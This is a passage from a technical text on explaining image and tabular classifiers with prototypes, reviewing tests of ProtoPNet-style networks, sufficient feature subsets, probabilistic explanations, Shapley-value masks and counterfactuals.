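The first reason is sound, although the sum can be long. With 2,000 prototypes, each species' total combines 2,000 scores and 2,000 weights. The second reason is true only of the final step, because the network that produces the embeddings is as opaque as it is in KMEx. The third reason has to be tested.

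High accuracy is not evidence that the explanations are right, because ProtoPNet computes its labels from the prototype vectors and does not use the pictures displayed with them. If a programming error attached the wrong training photograph to every prototype, the accuracy would stay the same.

### Test whether close patches look alike

An explanation by resemblance assumes that patches with similar embeddings look similar to a person, and that patches that look similar to a person have similar embeddings. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both assumptions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

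They first tried to move a prototype's best match to a different place in a photograph by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph and the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher score. For each of 200 photographs, they tried the five prototypes with the highest scores and counted a success if they could move the best match of at least one. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. The altered photographs in their examples still got the correct label.

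This proves that two patches can be close in the network's representation without looking alike, but it doesn't show that this is common. Such noise would not occur by accident, neural networks in general are vulnerable to it, and one success in five attempts is a lenient standard. Training the networks to withstand noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% in one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% in the other.

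The second experiment is more worrying because something like it could easily happen in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their photographs as JPEG files, as if the data had come from two sources. They then trained three networks on all 200 species. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. If accuracy on the other 100 species matched the overall figure in the first test and stayed the same in the second, the networks recognised only about 9% to 18% of the uncompressed photographs of species that had been compressed in training.

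The explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, the network displayed a bird's head beside a similar head from the training data, and most people would have accepted the match. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity score dropped sharply. The compression was a cue like the water in our collection. It was present in the boxes, but viewers couldn't see it as they could see water, and they had no reason to think it mattered.

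Compressing a random half of the training photographs of every species largely solved the problem. Accuracy on the originals was then 76% to 78%, and the scores still changed between versions, but less than before. Anyone can run a similar test on their own classifier by making changes a person would call trivial, such as compression or slightly different lighting, and checking whether the same prototypes still score highest.

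### Test whether the box marks the right region

The heatmap assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph, but the label doesn't depend on this. Swapping the grid's rows and columns after the first step would leave each prototype's highest score and the label unchanged, because each prototype would still be compared with the same 49 embeddings. But the box around a bill at the top right of the photograph would move to the bottom left.

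Carmichael and colleagues use the example of such an exchange to argue that the heatmap rests on an unverified assumption. Ordinary convolutional networks roughly preserve positions, so the boxes will usually be less wrong than in this example. The box can also be too small. An embedding's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can affect it. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that the average receptive field is the whole photograph in most of the networks used for part-prototypes. The smallest they found was about 70% of it. A score that appears to come from a small box around the bill could therefore depend partly on the water.

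Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the heatmap shows the pixels that the similarity score depends on. They masked the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest and measured how much of the score was left. If the heatmap is right, the score should fall quickly. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that uses its similarity scores in a decision tree instead of a weighted sum. They also tried PRP, a feature attribution method that traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels.

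The heatmap did very badly for ProtoTree on bird photographs. Averaged over deletions of up to 2% of the photograph, prototypes kept 98% of their score and the matching patches in test photographs kept 95% when the deleted pixels were chosen using the heatmap, compared with 77% and 65% when they were chosen using PRP. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even a poorly placed box tends to hit it.

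Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that most of a prototype's score depended on a small region of the photograph, despite the networks' large receptive fields. In a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the photograph, in the order given by PRP, removed four fifths of the average prototype's score. For ProtoTree, it took about 7%. However, the box was often in the wrong place.

A misplaced box can make a sound classifier look biased. According to the heatmaps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching test patches showed mostly background, compared with 0.5% of each according to PRP. An auditor who relied on the heatmaps would have concluded that the network recognised many birds by background such as branches. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work showing the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's heatmaps hid a network's reliance on an artefact. PRP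 is more reliable here, but its top 2% of pixels account for only part of ProtoTree's score, so the background could still have some influence.

Carmichael and colleagues propose a different remedy, PixPNet, which takes the embeddings from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and marks the whole receptive field instead of a box of arbitrary size. In one test, they started from a random image and restored the photograph's pixels in heatmap order until the similarity score returned to its original value. For a version with an average receptive field of 9.7% of the photograph, this took 13.0% of the pixels with the new heatmap and 84.1% with the old one.

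Versions with smaller receptive fields were somewhat less accurate. On uncropped bird photographs, this version was 75.3% accurate, and another, with a receptive field of 52.5% of the photograph, reached 79.8%. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field is the whole photograph, so the new method of marking regions can't narrow the score down to a part.

### Test whether a prototype keeps marking the same part

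A prototype that shows a head should also match heads in other photographs. Carmichael and colleagues measure this with a consistency score, using bird photographs in which people have marked the positions of bills, wings and other parts. A prototype is consistent if the region it matches contains the same part in at least 80% of the photographs of its species where that part is visible. Only 24.9% of the prototypes in a ProtoPNet were consistent.

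A companion measure, stability, checks whether a prototype still matches the same parts after someone adds noise to the photograph. ProtoPNet scored 58.9%. Both measures assume a matching region of 72 by 72 pixels, whatever the network's receptive field, so they are better for comparing networks than for judging a single one. They also can't detect a prototype that marks the head every time but whose score comes from somewhere else.

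### Test each part on its own

This last problem is worst in vision transformers, which are now widely used for image recognition. A transformer also divides a photograph into patches, but self-attention lets every patch's embedding take in information from all the others. After several layers, the embedding at the bill's position may contain a lot about the wings, the feet and the pond.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much classifiers depend on this. They took the regions that each classifier's explanations refer to and ran every region through the network alone, without the other patches. If the evidence really came from those regions, accuracy should have stayed about the same. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction, to see how much accuracy each design could recover. These are the results for the 200 bird species:

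| Classifier | Accuracy with the whole photograph | With each region alone | With each region alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (on a transformer) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Non-parametric part prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

A network trained on whole photographs may do badly on isolated parts simply because it has never seen them, which is a fair criticism of the middle column. Retraining is meant to address this. With retraining, PDiscoFormer recovers nearly all of its accuracy, so its parts contain enough information to recognise a bird, even if the original network took much of its information from elsewhere. The first three networks remain far below their original accuracy. ProtoViT's large drop is partly due to its choice of regions, because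 it reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the parts from their own model.

They also ran a test that changed only the photograph, replacing a part with the average colour and measuring how much of the evidence the classifier still credited to that part. The five classifiers in the table kept between 66% and 86%, with ProtoPNet at 83.7%. At that rate, the bill that scored 2.40 in our example would still score about 2.0 if it were painted over. Blurring the part or filling it with noise led to the same conclusion.

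The part scores therefore poorly predicted what would happen if a part were removed. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked the parts by the contribution the explanation assigned to them, and again by the actual effect of removing them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings always agreed, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.17 for ProtoPNet and no higher than 0.34 for any of the five.

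Text classifiers built on transformers need the same check, because self-attention also mixes information between words. If an explanation matches one phrase in a review to a prototype, the tester can run that phrase through the network alone and compare the scores with and without the rest of the review.

### Networks that keep the parts separate

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that should pass this test by design. It divides the object in a photograph into up to six parts and processes each one separately. Some evidence lies in how parts go together, such as a particular head with a particular wing, so it also processes every pair of parts. The total for class $c$ is

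$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{u<v} z_c^{(uv)}$$

where $z_c^{(k)}$ compares part $k$ with a prototype of that part, and $z_c^{(uv)}$ compares a pair of parts with a prototype of that pair. The explanation shows how much each term favoured the chosen class over the average of the three runners-up, so it answers a contrastive question, with three foils at once.

Isolation lowered accuracy only slightly on the bird photographs, from 92.6% for the same model with ordinary self-attention to 91.9% for IsoPartFormer. The correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing that part was 0.94.

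In a swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part with the same part from a photograph of another class. On datasets of closely related classes, such as bird species and car models, the new part's evidence pointed to the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and to the donor's class in 57% to 80%. The terms for the other parts barely changed. The 0.5% figure is about what chance would produce with 200 classes, as expected if no information leaks in from the rest of the photograph. In most of the remaining cases, the part pointed to a third class, perhaps because related species often have similar wings or tails. The swap test covered only IsoPartFormer, so it doesn't show how much worse other networks would do.

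IsoPartFormer does not separate the parts completely. It finds them with features from a network that processes the whole photograph, and it weights each part by the share of the object it covers, so a change to the wing could alter the outline or the weight of the head. The prototypes are also learned vectors, which the explanation illustrates with the same part from training photographs. The question that Hoffmann and colleagues raised therefore remains, because an isolated head could still match a prototype for a reason that nobody can see.

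*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) also cuts parts out of the image and masks the rest, so the masked pixels can't contribute to a part's score. The model assigns each part to a prototype that has a list of named concepts, such as "grey hair", and computes the label from those concepts. If the concepts don't match the prototype's picture, a person can correct the list or delete the prototype.

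Colamonaco and colleagues also address a weakness in how ProtoPNet displays its prototypes. ProtoPNet takes a prototype's embedding from a network that has processed the whole training photograph, but shows the viewer only a box from that photograph. Their method computes the embedding from the prototype's picture alone, so it can't contain anything the picture lacks. It could still contain something a viewer overlooks, such as traces of compression. The method requires training images with concept labels, which another AI model can supply, and a model that can cut out the parts.

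### Prototypes that collapse onto one part

An explanation can correctly show which parts a network used and still be poor if all the prototypes show the same part. ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't require the ten prototypes of a species to differ. If all ten match the head with a score of 2.40, the total is 24.0, and there seem to be ten pieces of evidence when there is only one.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, call this prototype collapse and trace it to the way classifiers learn. Late in training, the embeddings of a class move toward their common average, because this makes the classes easier to separate. The prototypes move with them and end up in the same place. The argument describes a tendency, and real networks can stop well short of full collapse. If the collapse were complete, every patch of a bird would have the same embedding and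 the heatmap would be flat, but the woodpecker example has separate matches for head and wing.

Earlier methods added a penalty for prototypes that were too similar, which the pressure to classify correctly can override. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of a class to be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so they can't coincide. A patch with embedding $f$ then receives the score

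$$E(f)=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot f)^2$$

where $u_k$ are the prototypes and $\sigma_k$ are non-negative weights. Training can reduce a weight to exactly zero, so a class that needs only three prototypes doesn't have to use ten. Jia and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and more faithful than earlier interpretable models.

Even when prototypes are at right angles to each other, different sets of them can define the same classifier but explain it differently. Take a patch with the embedding $f=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and two prototypes with weights of 1. If the prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, they contribute 0.36 and 0.64. If they are $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, they contribute 1 and 0. The total is 1 in both cases, and the two sets also give equal totals for every other patch.

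Jia and colleagues recognise this problem and add two penalties to reduce the ambiguity that unequal weights leave. One favours prototypes that respond to a small area of the photograph, and the other penalises pairs of prototypes that respond to the same area. These preferences are sensible because people can more easily understand a head and a wing than two overlapping mixtures of both. But the choice between equivalent sets of prototypes then depends on which is easier to understand, since the classifier would assign the same labels with either set.

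## Finding which features of a prototype mattered, for any classifier

Part-prototype networks identify the parts they compared only because they were built and trained to do so. For a classifier already in use, we have to work out afterwards which features of a prototype mattered. We can reduce the prototype to the feature values that guarantee its label, or score the features of both the prototype and the new input and look for those that matter in both. With pictures, we can also change one property at a time and measure the effect.

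### Reducing a prototype to what guarantees its label

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a formula for sufficient subsets, the sets of feature values that guarantee a label whatever the other features are. If a prototype $v$ has the label $c$, a set of features $X$ is sufficient when

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Big]\rightarrow h(x)=c$$

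In words, every possible input that matches the prototype on the features in $X$ gets the label $c$. A whole prototype always meets this condition, because fixing every feature leaves only the prototype itself. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, call this the trivial explanation and consider it useless to users. The useful sufficient subsets are the minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if we take away any feature. A simple loop finds one:

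1. Fix all the features at the prototype's values.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Check whether every input that matches the remaining fixed features still gets the label $c$.
4. If so, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had one turn.

Each feature needs to be tested only once, because if freeing it breaks the guarantee when many others are fixed, freeing it will also break the guarantee when fewer are.

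Here is the loop for the mallard on the lake, with the classifier that uses only shape and the one that uses only background:

| Step | Shape classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Free the background | A duck on land is still a "waterbird", so the background stays free | A duck on land becomes a "landbird", so the background is fixed again |
| Free the shape | A sparrow becomes a "landbird", so the shape is fixed again | A sparrow on water is still a "waterbird", so the shape stays free |
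| What remains | Duck shape | Water |

The loop distinguishes the classifiers because it tests a duck on land, which no photograph in the collection showed. It also supplies the step missing from the reasoning of the woman with the pond photograph. If the loop reduces the mallard to its shape and her bird has that shape, the classifier had to return "waterbird". If her bird has a different shape, this reduced prototype does not explain the label she got, and the explainer should look for another.

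The result can depend on the order in which we free the features. Suppose a classifier returns "waterbird" for anything that is duck-shaped or on water. For the mallard, freeing the background first leaves the shape as the feature that mattered, while freeing the shape first leaves the water. Both answers are correct, so anyone who reports only one should not call it *the* reason.

Even when people can read a classifier, they may need to work out which features mattered. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards that checks five squares before returning a certain label. An X in the top-right corner and another in the bottom-right are enough to guarantee that label, so an explanation that gave the whole path through the tree would include three irrelevant squares.

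### From one prototype to rules for the class

A minimal sufficient subset of a prototype is also a rule about the class, since every input with those values is assigned to that class. Marques-Silva calls such a rule a global abductive explanation. One of his examples is a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin by applying rules in order. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal with many teeth is a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not a dolphin, and any remaining animal is. The possible lengths are 3, 4 and 5.

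Take as a prototype an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5. The loop frees the teeth and the beak and leaves "no gills and a length of 5". Two other combinations also guarantee "dolphin": no gills with many teeth, and no gills with a length of 3. Together, these three rules cover the whole class. (Marques-Silva's own table leaves out the rule with a length of 5, although he derives it when he explains a single animal.)

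A prototype paired with a rule answers the class question better than a prototype alone. The prototype shows an example of what the classifier labels a dolphin, and the rule shows that the animal's beak is irrelevant to that label. An explainer could print the rule under each prototype and count how many members of the class match at least one rule. If many match none, the class needs more prototypes.

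### The cost of a guarantee

The loop makes only one check per feature, but each check covers every input that matches the fixed features. If five of 30 yes-or-no features are fixed, one check covers $2^{25}$ inputs, or about 34 million. A classifier that takes a millisecond per input would need more than nine hours to complete it.

Marques-Silva translates the classifier into a logical formula, which avoids having to try the inputs one by one. A program called a solver then looks for an input that matches the fixed features but gets a different label. If it proves that none exists, the set of fixed features is sufficient. The translation requires the classifier's internals, so the method is model-agnostic in its definition but not in practice. Marques-Silva reports that the problem is easy for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, and hard in theory for random forests, although solvers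 can usually handle them. Amgoud and colleagues note that success with neural networks has been limited to fairly small ones.

Some classifiers allow a shortcut. Marques-Silva gives the example of a program that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10. The score is

$$\max(0.3\times\text{quiz}+0.6\times\text{exam}+0.1\times\text{homework},\ \text{project})$$

and a score of 9 or more earns an A. Suppose the prototype of an A student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project. A higher mark never lowers the grade, so the explainer can check each set by giving the free marks their lowest value, 0. Without the homework and project marks, the score is still 9. Freeing the quiz as well lowers it to 6, and freeing the exam instead lowers it to 3. The quiz and exam marks are therefore sufficient, and finding this out took four runs of the classifier, although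 there are 14,641 possible combinations of marks.

Checking only the records in a dataset saves time and works for any classifier. With $m$ records and $n$ features, the number of steps grows only as $mn^2$. However, the two bird classifiers assign the same class to every photograph in the collection, so shape alone and background alone both pass the check for either classifier.

The shortcut can also produce explanations that contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. "Gives milk" is enough to classify the antelope as a mammal, because every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal. "Has feathers" is similarly enough to classify the crow as a bird. An animal with both features would therefore have to be both a mammal and a bird. They prove that no method of this kind can always provide an explanation, keep it minimal with respect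 to the data and avoid such contradictions. When they required explanations not to contradict each other, one explanation for the antelope contained 14 of the 16 features.

### Settling for a high probability

Minimal sufficient subsets can be too long to help anyone. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. They therefore limit the number of features and look for the set that makes the label as predictable as possible. For an input $x$ and a set of features $K$, the probability to maximise is

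$$P\big[h(z)=h(x)\,\big|\,z_K=x_K\big]$$

where $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on $K$. A sufficient subset has a probability of 1.

For example, suppose a classifier returns "waterbird" if at least two of three features are present: webbed feet, a flat bill and water. A mallard on a lake has all three. If we fix only the webbed feet, and each of the other two features is independently present half the time, the label stays the same with probability 0.75. If we also fix the bill, the probability is 1.

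Koriche and Bounia focus mainly on the average of this probability over all inputs, which measures how well a set of features accounts for the classifier as a whole. Feet and bill have an average of only 0.75. They determine the label when a bird has both or neither, but when it has only one, the label depends on the water. Unlike Marques-Silva's global explanations, this explanation lists features without their values. It shows a reader which features of any prototype to look at first.

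The average can be calculated from a formula for the classifier. If we write "present" and "waterbird" as $+1$ and their opposites as $-1$, the two-out-of-three classifier is

$$h=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

Let $W_K$ be the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain only features in $K$. The average probability is then $\tfrac12(1+W_K)$. For feet and bill, $W_K=\tfrac14+\tfrac14$, which gives 0.75 again. Koriche and Bounia prove that this formula holds for any classifier with two classes, provided that the features are independent. Their method needs no access to the classifier's internals. It estimates the large coefficients by submitting inputs and reading outputs, drops features that contribute little, and tries every small set of the remaining features. Finding the best small set for a single input is much harder in general, even for decision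 trees.

The new method was compared with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. The greedy method has trouble when features matter only in combination, because no single one of them helps. On artificial classifiers built this way, the greedy method found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the new method found it in all 130. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy one in 211. But the greedy method's largest shortfall in the published results was only 0.018, and it finished in a fraction of a second, while the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features. The greedy method seems good enough for most purposes, unless there is reason to suspect that features matter only in combination.

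The guarantee was also weak in these experiments. Koriche and Bounia allowed the method's error to be up to 0.35 above the best possible, though the error can't exceed 0.5, and they used a hundredth of the samples their proof requires. The method did far better than this in practice, so the evidence for it comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

A strict sufficient subset is worth computing when someone may challenge the decision and solvers can handle that type of classifier. Otherwise, or when the strict subset is too long to read, the probabilistic version is more practical, and an explainer should print the probability beside it.

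### Comparing the input with its prototype

When a table has many columns, someone explaining a prediction may only want to show the reader which columns are worth comparing. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski use feature attributions to pick these columns. Their method scores each feature's importance for the new input $x$ and for its nearest prototype $p$, then highlights the features that matter in both.

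The scores can come from any attribution method that gives one number per feature. Karolczak and Stefanowski used two methods designed for trees, Tree Interpreter and Tree SHAP. Tree SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose we fix the features to the input's values one at a time, and the classifier's average output changes as we go. A feature's Shapley value is the change from fixing that feature, averaged over all possible orders.

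Let $\phi_l(x)$ be the score of feature $l$. An optional step converts the scores into shares of their squared total, and the method then multiplies the shares of the input and the prototype:

$$\hat\phi_l(x)=\frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_k\phi_k(x)^2},\qquad w_l=\hat\phi_l(x)\,\hat\phi_l(p)$$

The simplest rule highlights every feature whose weight $w_l$ is above the average weight. Other rules highlight a fixed number of features, either the square root or the logarithm of the total, rounded up. The list of highlighted features is called a mask.

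Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the calculation with a classifier of apple quality. The weights they print do not follow from the formula, however. The last row here is a recalculation:

| | Size | Weight | Sweetness | Crunchiness | Juiciness | Ripeness | Acidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the apple | −2.77 | −1.08 | −1.72 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 3.65 | 0.31 |
| Score for the prototype | −0.97 | −0.20 | −3.07 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 3.16 | −0.52 |
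| Printed weight | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Recalculated weight | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.000 |

The printed mask highlights size, sweetness and ripeness, but the formula selects only sweetness and ripeness. For size, the apple's squared score is 7.67 out of a total of 27.16, a share of 0.283. The prototype's is 0.94 out of 20.93, a share of 0.045. The product of the two shares is 0.013, well below the average weight of 0.042. Without the conversion into shares, size still falls below the average, with a weight of 2.69 against 2.78. The rule based on the square root would highlight three features, including size. Whether size is highlighted therefore depends on a choice of rule that is unrelated to the apple or the classifier.

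Squaring also removes the signs, so a feature that counts towards the label in one case and against it in the other can get a high weight. A careful explainer would check the signs before saying that the feature played the same role in both cases.

The highlighted features are similarly important for the input and the prototype, but their values may be quite different. In an example from a diabetes dataset, the method highlights only glucose, although the patient's level is 102 and the originally selected prototype's is 62. The mask shows that the classifier relied on glucose for both patients, but not which glucose levels would have led to the same label.

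Karolczak and Stefanowski also use the attributions to choose the prototypes. They add a term to the k-medoids sum:

$$f(P)=\sum_i\min_{p\in P}\Big(d(x_i,p)+\beta\sum_l w_l(x_i,p)\Big)$$

For the same patient, this selects a different prototype, with a glucose level of 125, and the method now also highlights age and a score for family history of diabetes. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that these are established risk factors. This makes the explanation more plausible to a doctor, but not necessarily more faithful to the forest, which may use a well-known risk factor very little.

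The added term is meant to make the prototypes vary more in which features they rely on. As printed, though, the weights are high when an input and a prototype rely on the same features, and the algorithm minimizes the sum. If two prototypes are equally distant from a patient, the algorithm will therefore choose the one that shares fewer important features with her. This may well produce variety across the whole set, but it works against finding alike parts for any one patient.

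The extra term does not clearly improve fidelity. Karolczak and Stefanowski ran the fidelity test described earlier with and without it. With the better of the two attribution methods in each comparison, fidelity rose in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in four. Their statistical test of the feature-informed version against the original gave $p\approx0.068$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also favoured the new version because it had more settings to tune. The term usually seems to do no harm, but some of the losses were large. On the apple data, for example, the fidelity of SM-A fell from 0.787 to 0.611 with Tree SHAP.

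The features a mask highlights are also not guaranteed to determine the prototype's class on their own. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that deleting the other features can send the prototype to different leaves in the forest and change its class, so they show the whole record and use the mask only to guide the reader's attention. This is the right way to use a mask, since it would be wrong to tell a refused applicant that the highlighted columns alone decided her case. It suits tree ensembles especially well because their attributions are quick to compute.

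### Changing one property at a time

Neither method so far is much help with a photograph whose relevant property is its colour or texture, because these are not separate columns in the data. Nauta and colleagues deal with this problem in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, which adds an explanation in words to the image patches of ProtoPNet. They change the hue, texture, shape, contrast or saturation of a picture and see how much its similarity to the prototype falls. If $x^{(i)}$ is the picture with property $i$ changed and $s$ is the similarity score, the importance of the property is

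$$\Delta_i=s(x,p)-s(x^{(i)},p)$$

Suppose a patch scores 2.40 for similarity to a mallard's bill. Changing the hue lowers the score to 0.69, and changing the saturation lowers it to 2.24. The importance of each feature is the drop in score, which is 1.71 for hue and 0.16 for saturation, so the viewer can be told that the network matched the two bills mostly by hue.

An ordinary classifier doesn't use similarity to a prototype, and a score borrowed from some other network would only show which properties that other network responds to. But the idea of changing one property at a time carries over if we measure the classifier's own output instead:

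$$\Delta_i=p(C\mid x)-p(C\mid x^{(i)})$$

The explainer can make the same change to the prototype and to the new photograph. If turning both pictures grey makes the classifier much less confident in "waterbird", colour mattered in both, and she can mention it as something they share. This test takes two runs of the classifier per picture and property, and doesn't require access to its internals. It is usually the best place to start for photographs, because viewers can name the properties being changed. The same procedure works for tables and text if she changes a column or a phrase.

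Changing one property at a time has two weaknesses. First, some properties are hard to change separately. Distorting a bird's shape, for example, also disturbs the texture of its feathers. Second, single changes miss features that can substitute for each other. With the classifier that accepts anything duck-shaped or on water, changing only the mallard's shape or only the background has no effect, so both seem unimportant, but changing them together changes the label. At least some pairs of properties are therefore worth testing.

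### Prototypes of how the classifier reached a label

All these methods start from a typical input and then find which of its features mattered. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) reverse the order in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. For each photograph in a class, they first compute how much each concept inside a neural network contributed to the label. A concept here is a pattern that a unit in a hidden layer detects. They then look for typical combinations of contributions, so each prototype represents a typical way the network arrived at the class.

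Suppose a network has one unit for duck shapes and one for water. In some photographs their contributions are close to $(0.9,\,0.1)$, and in others they are close to $(0.1,\,0.9)$. Each group gets its own prototype, even though a mallard on a lake could illustrate either. A new photograph with contributions of $(0.2,\,0.7)$ is about 0.92 from the first group's centre and 0.22 from the second's, so the network labelled it mainly because of the water, which an ordinary prototype would not have shown.

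The method needs access to the network's internals to find the concepts and calculate their contributions. Viewers also have to work out what each concept is from example pictures, with the same risk of seeing the wrong resemblance. The method suits developers who have the network and suspect that it reaches one label in several ways.

### Answering "why C rather than D?"

A counterfactual explanation answers the contrastive question directly. If the background classifier labels a duck on a lawn "landbird", the answer to "why not 'waterbird'?" is that it would have been a "waterbird" on water. Adapting Marques-Silva's definition to a chosen alternative $D$, a set of features $Y$ can answer the question if

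$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\notin Y}x_i=v_i\Big]\wedge h(x)=D$$

This means that some input differing from $v$ only on the features in $Y$ gets the label $D$. The minimal sets are again the useful ones.

A counterfactual must change at least one feature from every sufficient subset, because the features in a sufficient subset guarantee the label if they all stay the same. In the tic-tac-toe example, the two corners together guarantee the label, so changing either of them can alter it. With the classifier that accepts ducks or water, either feature alone is sufficient for the mallard, so a counterfactual has to change both. Marques-Silva describes how researchers use this relationship to find one kind of explanation from the other.

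Prototypes offer a simple way to find a counterfactual for any classifier. The explainer takes a prototype of the class $D$ and replaces its values with the input's, one by one, keeping each replacement that leaves the label at $D$. Take the bank that approves older homeowners with high incomes and refuses young tenants with low ones. If its classifier uses only income, the prototype of an approved applicant is still approved when given a refused tenant's age and housing. It is refused when given her income too, so the explainer undoes that change. The two records then differ only in income, so the tenant learns that she doesn't need to buy a house to be approved.

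This search runs the classifier once per feature. It starts from a record that the classifier labels $D$, so it always ends with one. It may miss a smaller change, so the explainer should try several prototypes and different feature orders.

### Impossible inputs

Nearly all these methods run the classifier on inputs that nobody has seen. Some of those inputs could not exist, and the classifier's predictions for them may be meaningless. For example, on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Koriche and Bounia's method selected three features to account for a neural network's predictions: being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being under 25. They treat the features as independent, so their test inputs include people who are both over 31 and under 25. Two of the eight combinations of these features are impossible in this way. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that assuming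 independence misses real dependencies in the data.

Using only realistic inputs can hide which feature a classifier uses. Suppose we calculate Shapley values for the mallard on the lake, counting "waterbird" as 1 and "landbird" as 0. If shape and background vary independently, the shape classifier gives shape a score of $\tfrac12$ and background a score of 0, and the background classifier does the reverse. If we allow only combinations from the collection, where every duck is on water, fixing either feature determines the other. The two features then share the credit equally, and each gets $\tfrac14$ for both classifiers.

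The solution is to exclude impossible inputs but keep possible ones that are missing from the data. Nobody can be both over 31 and under 25, so that combination should be excluded. A photograph of a duck on a lawn should be kept, because it is possible even though the collection has none, and it is the best test available. Marques-Silva describes early research on adding such constraints to the search for sufficient subsets. Someone who knows the subject has to write them, because a program that learned them from the collection would also rule out ducks on land.

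### Attribution methods that disagree

The quality of a mask depends on the scores used to make it, and attribution methods can give different scores for the same classifier. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. One of their classifiers has four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input $(0,0,0,0)$ it returns 0, and because the last three features are all 0, it would do so whatever the value of the first. Yet the first feature has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

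If the input and its prototype both have these scores, the averaging rule from *Alike Parts* highlights only the first feature, which is the only one that could not have changed this label.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every classifier with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always return the same label. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. That figure makes the problem sound more common than it is, because a classifier counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. By their own counts, the problem affects about 10% of all combinations of classifier and input, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in about 0.2% of them.

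They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That seems too strong, because the two methods measure different things. Knowing that the first feature is 0 raises the classifier's average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value correctly shows this push towards 1. The sufficient subset shows that the first feature cannot change the label when the other three features are 0. The mistake is to treat a feature's average effect as proof that the label depended on it. Before using a mask for an important decision, an explainer should change the highlighted features, and some of the others, and see whether the label changes.

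### Faithfulness measures that disagree

Measuring which explanation is more faithful may not settle such disputes, because different measures of faithfulness can rank explanations differently. A keeping test fixes the features in the explanation and varies the rest. If the explanation is faithful, the label should stay the same. A removal test takes away the features in the explanation and leaves the rest, and the label should change.

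Suppose a classifier returns "waterbird" for any bird with webbed feet and a flat bill, and also for any bird with water and reeds behind it. The prototype is a mallard on a reedy lake, which has all four features. Two explainers each name two of them:

| Explanation | Label stays the same when we keep only these | Label changes when we remove these |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet and flat bill | Always | No |
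| Webbed feet and water | 75% of the time | Yes |

The percentage assumes that each of the other features is present half the time. Both tests are valid, but they measure different things. The keeping test measures whether the features were enough for the label, so it favours the feet and bill, which guarantee it. The removal test measures whether the features were necessary, so it favours the feet and water, because neither combination is complete without them.

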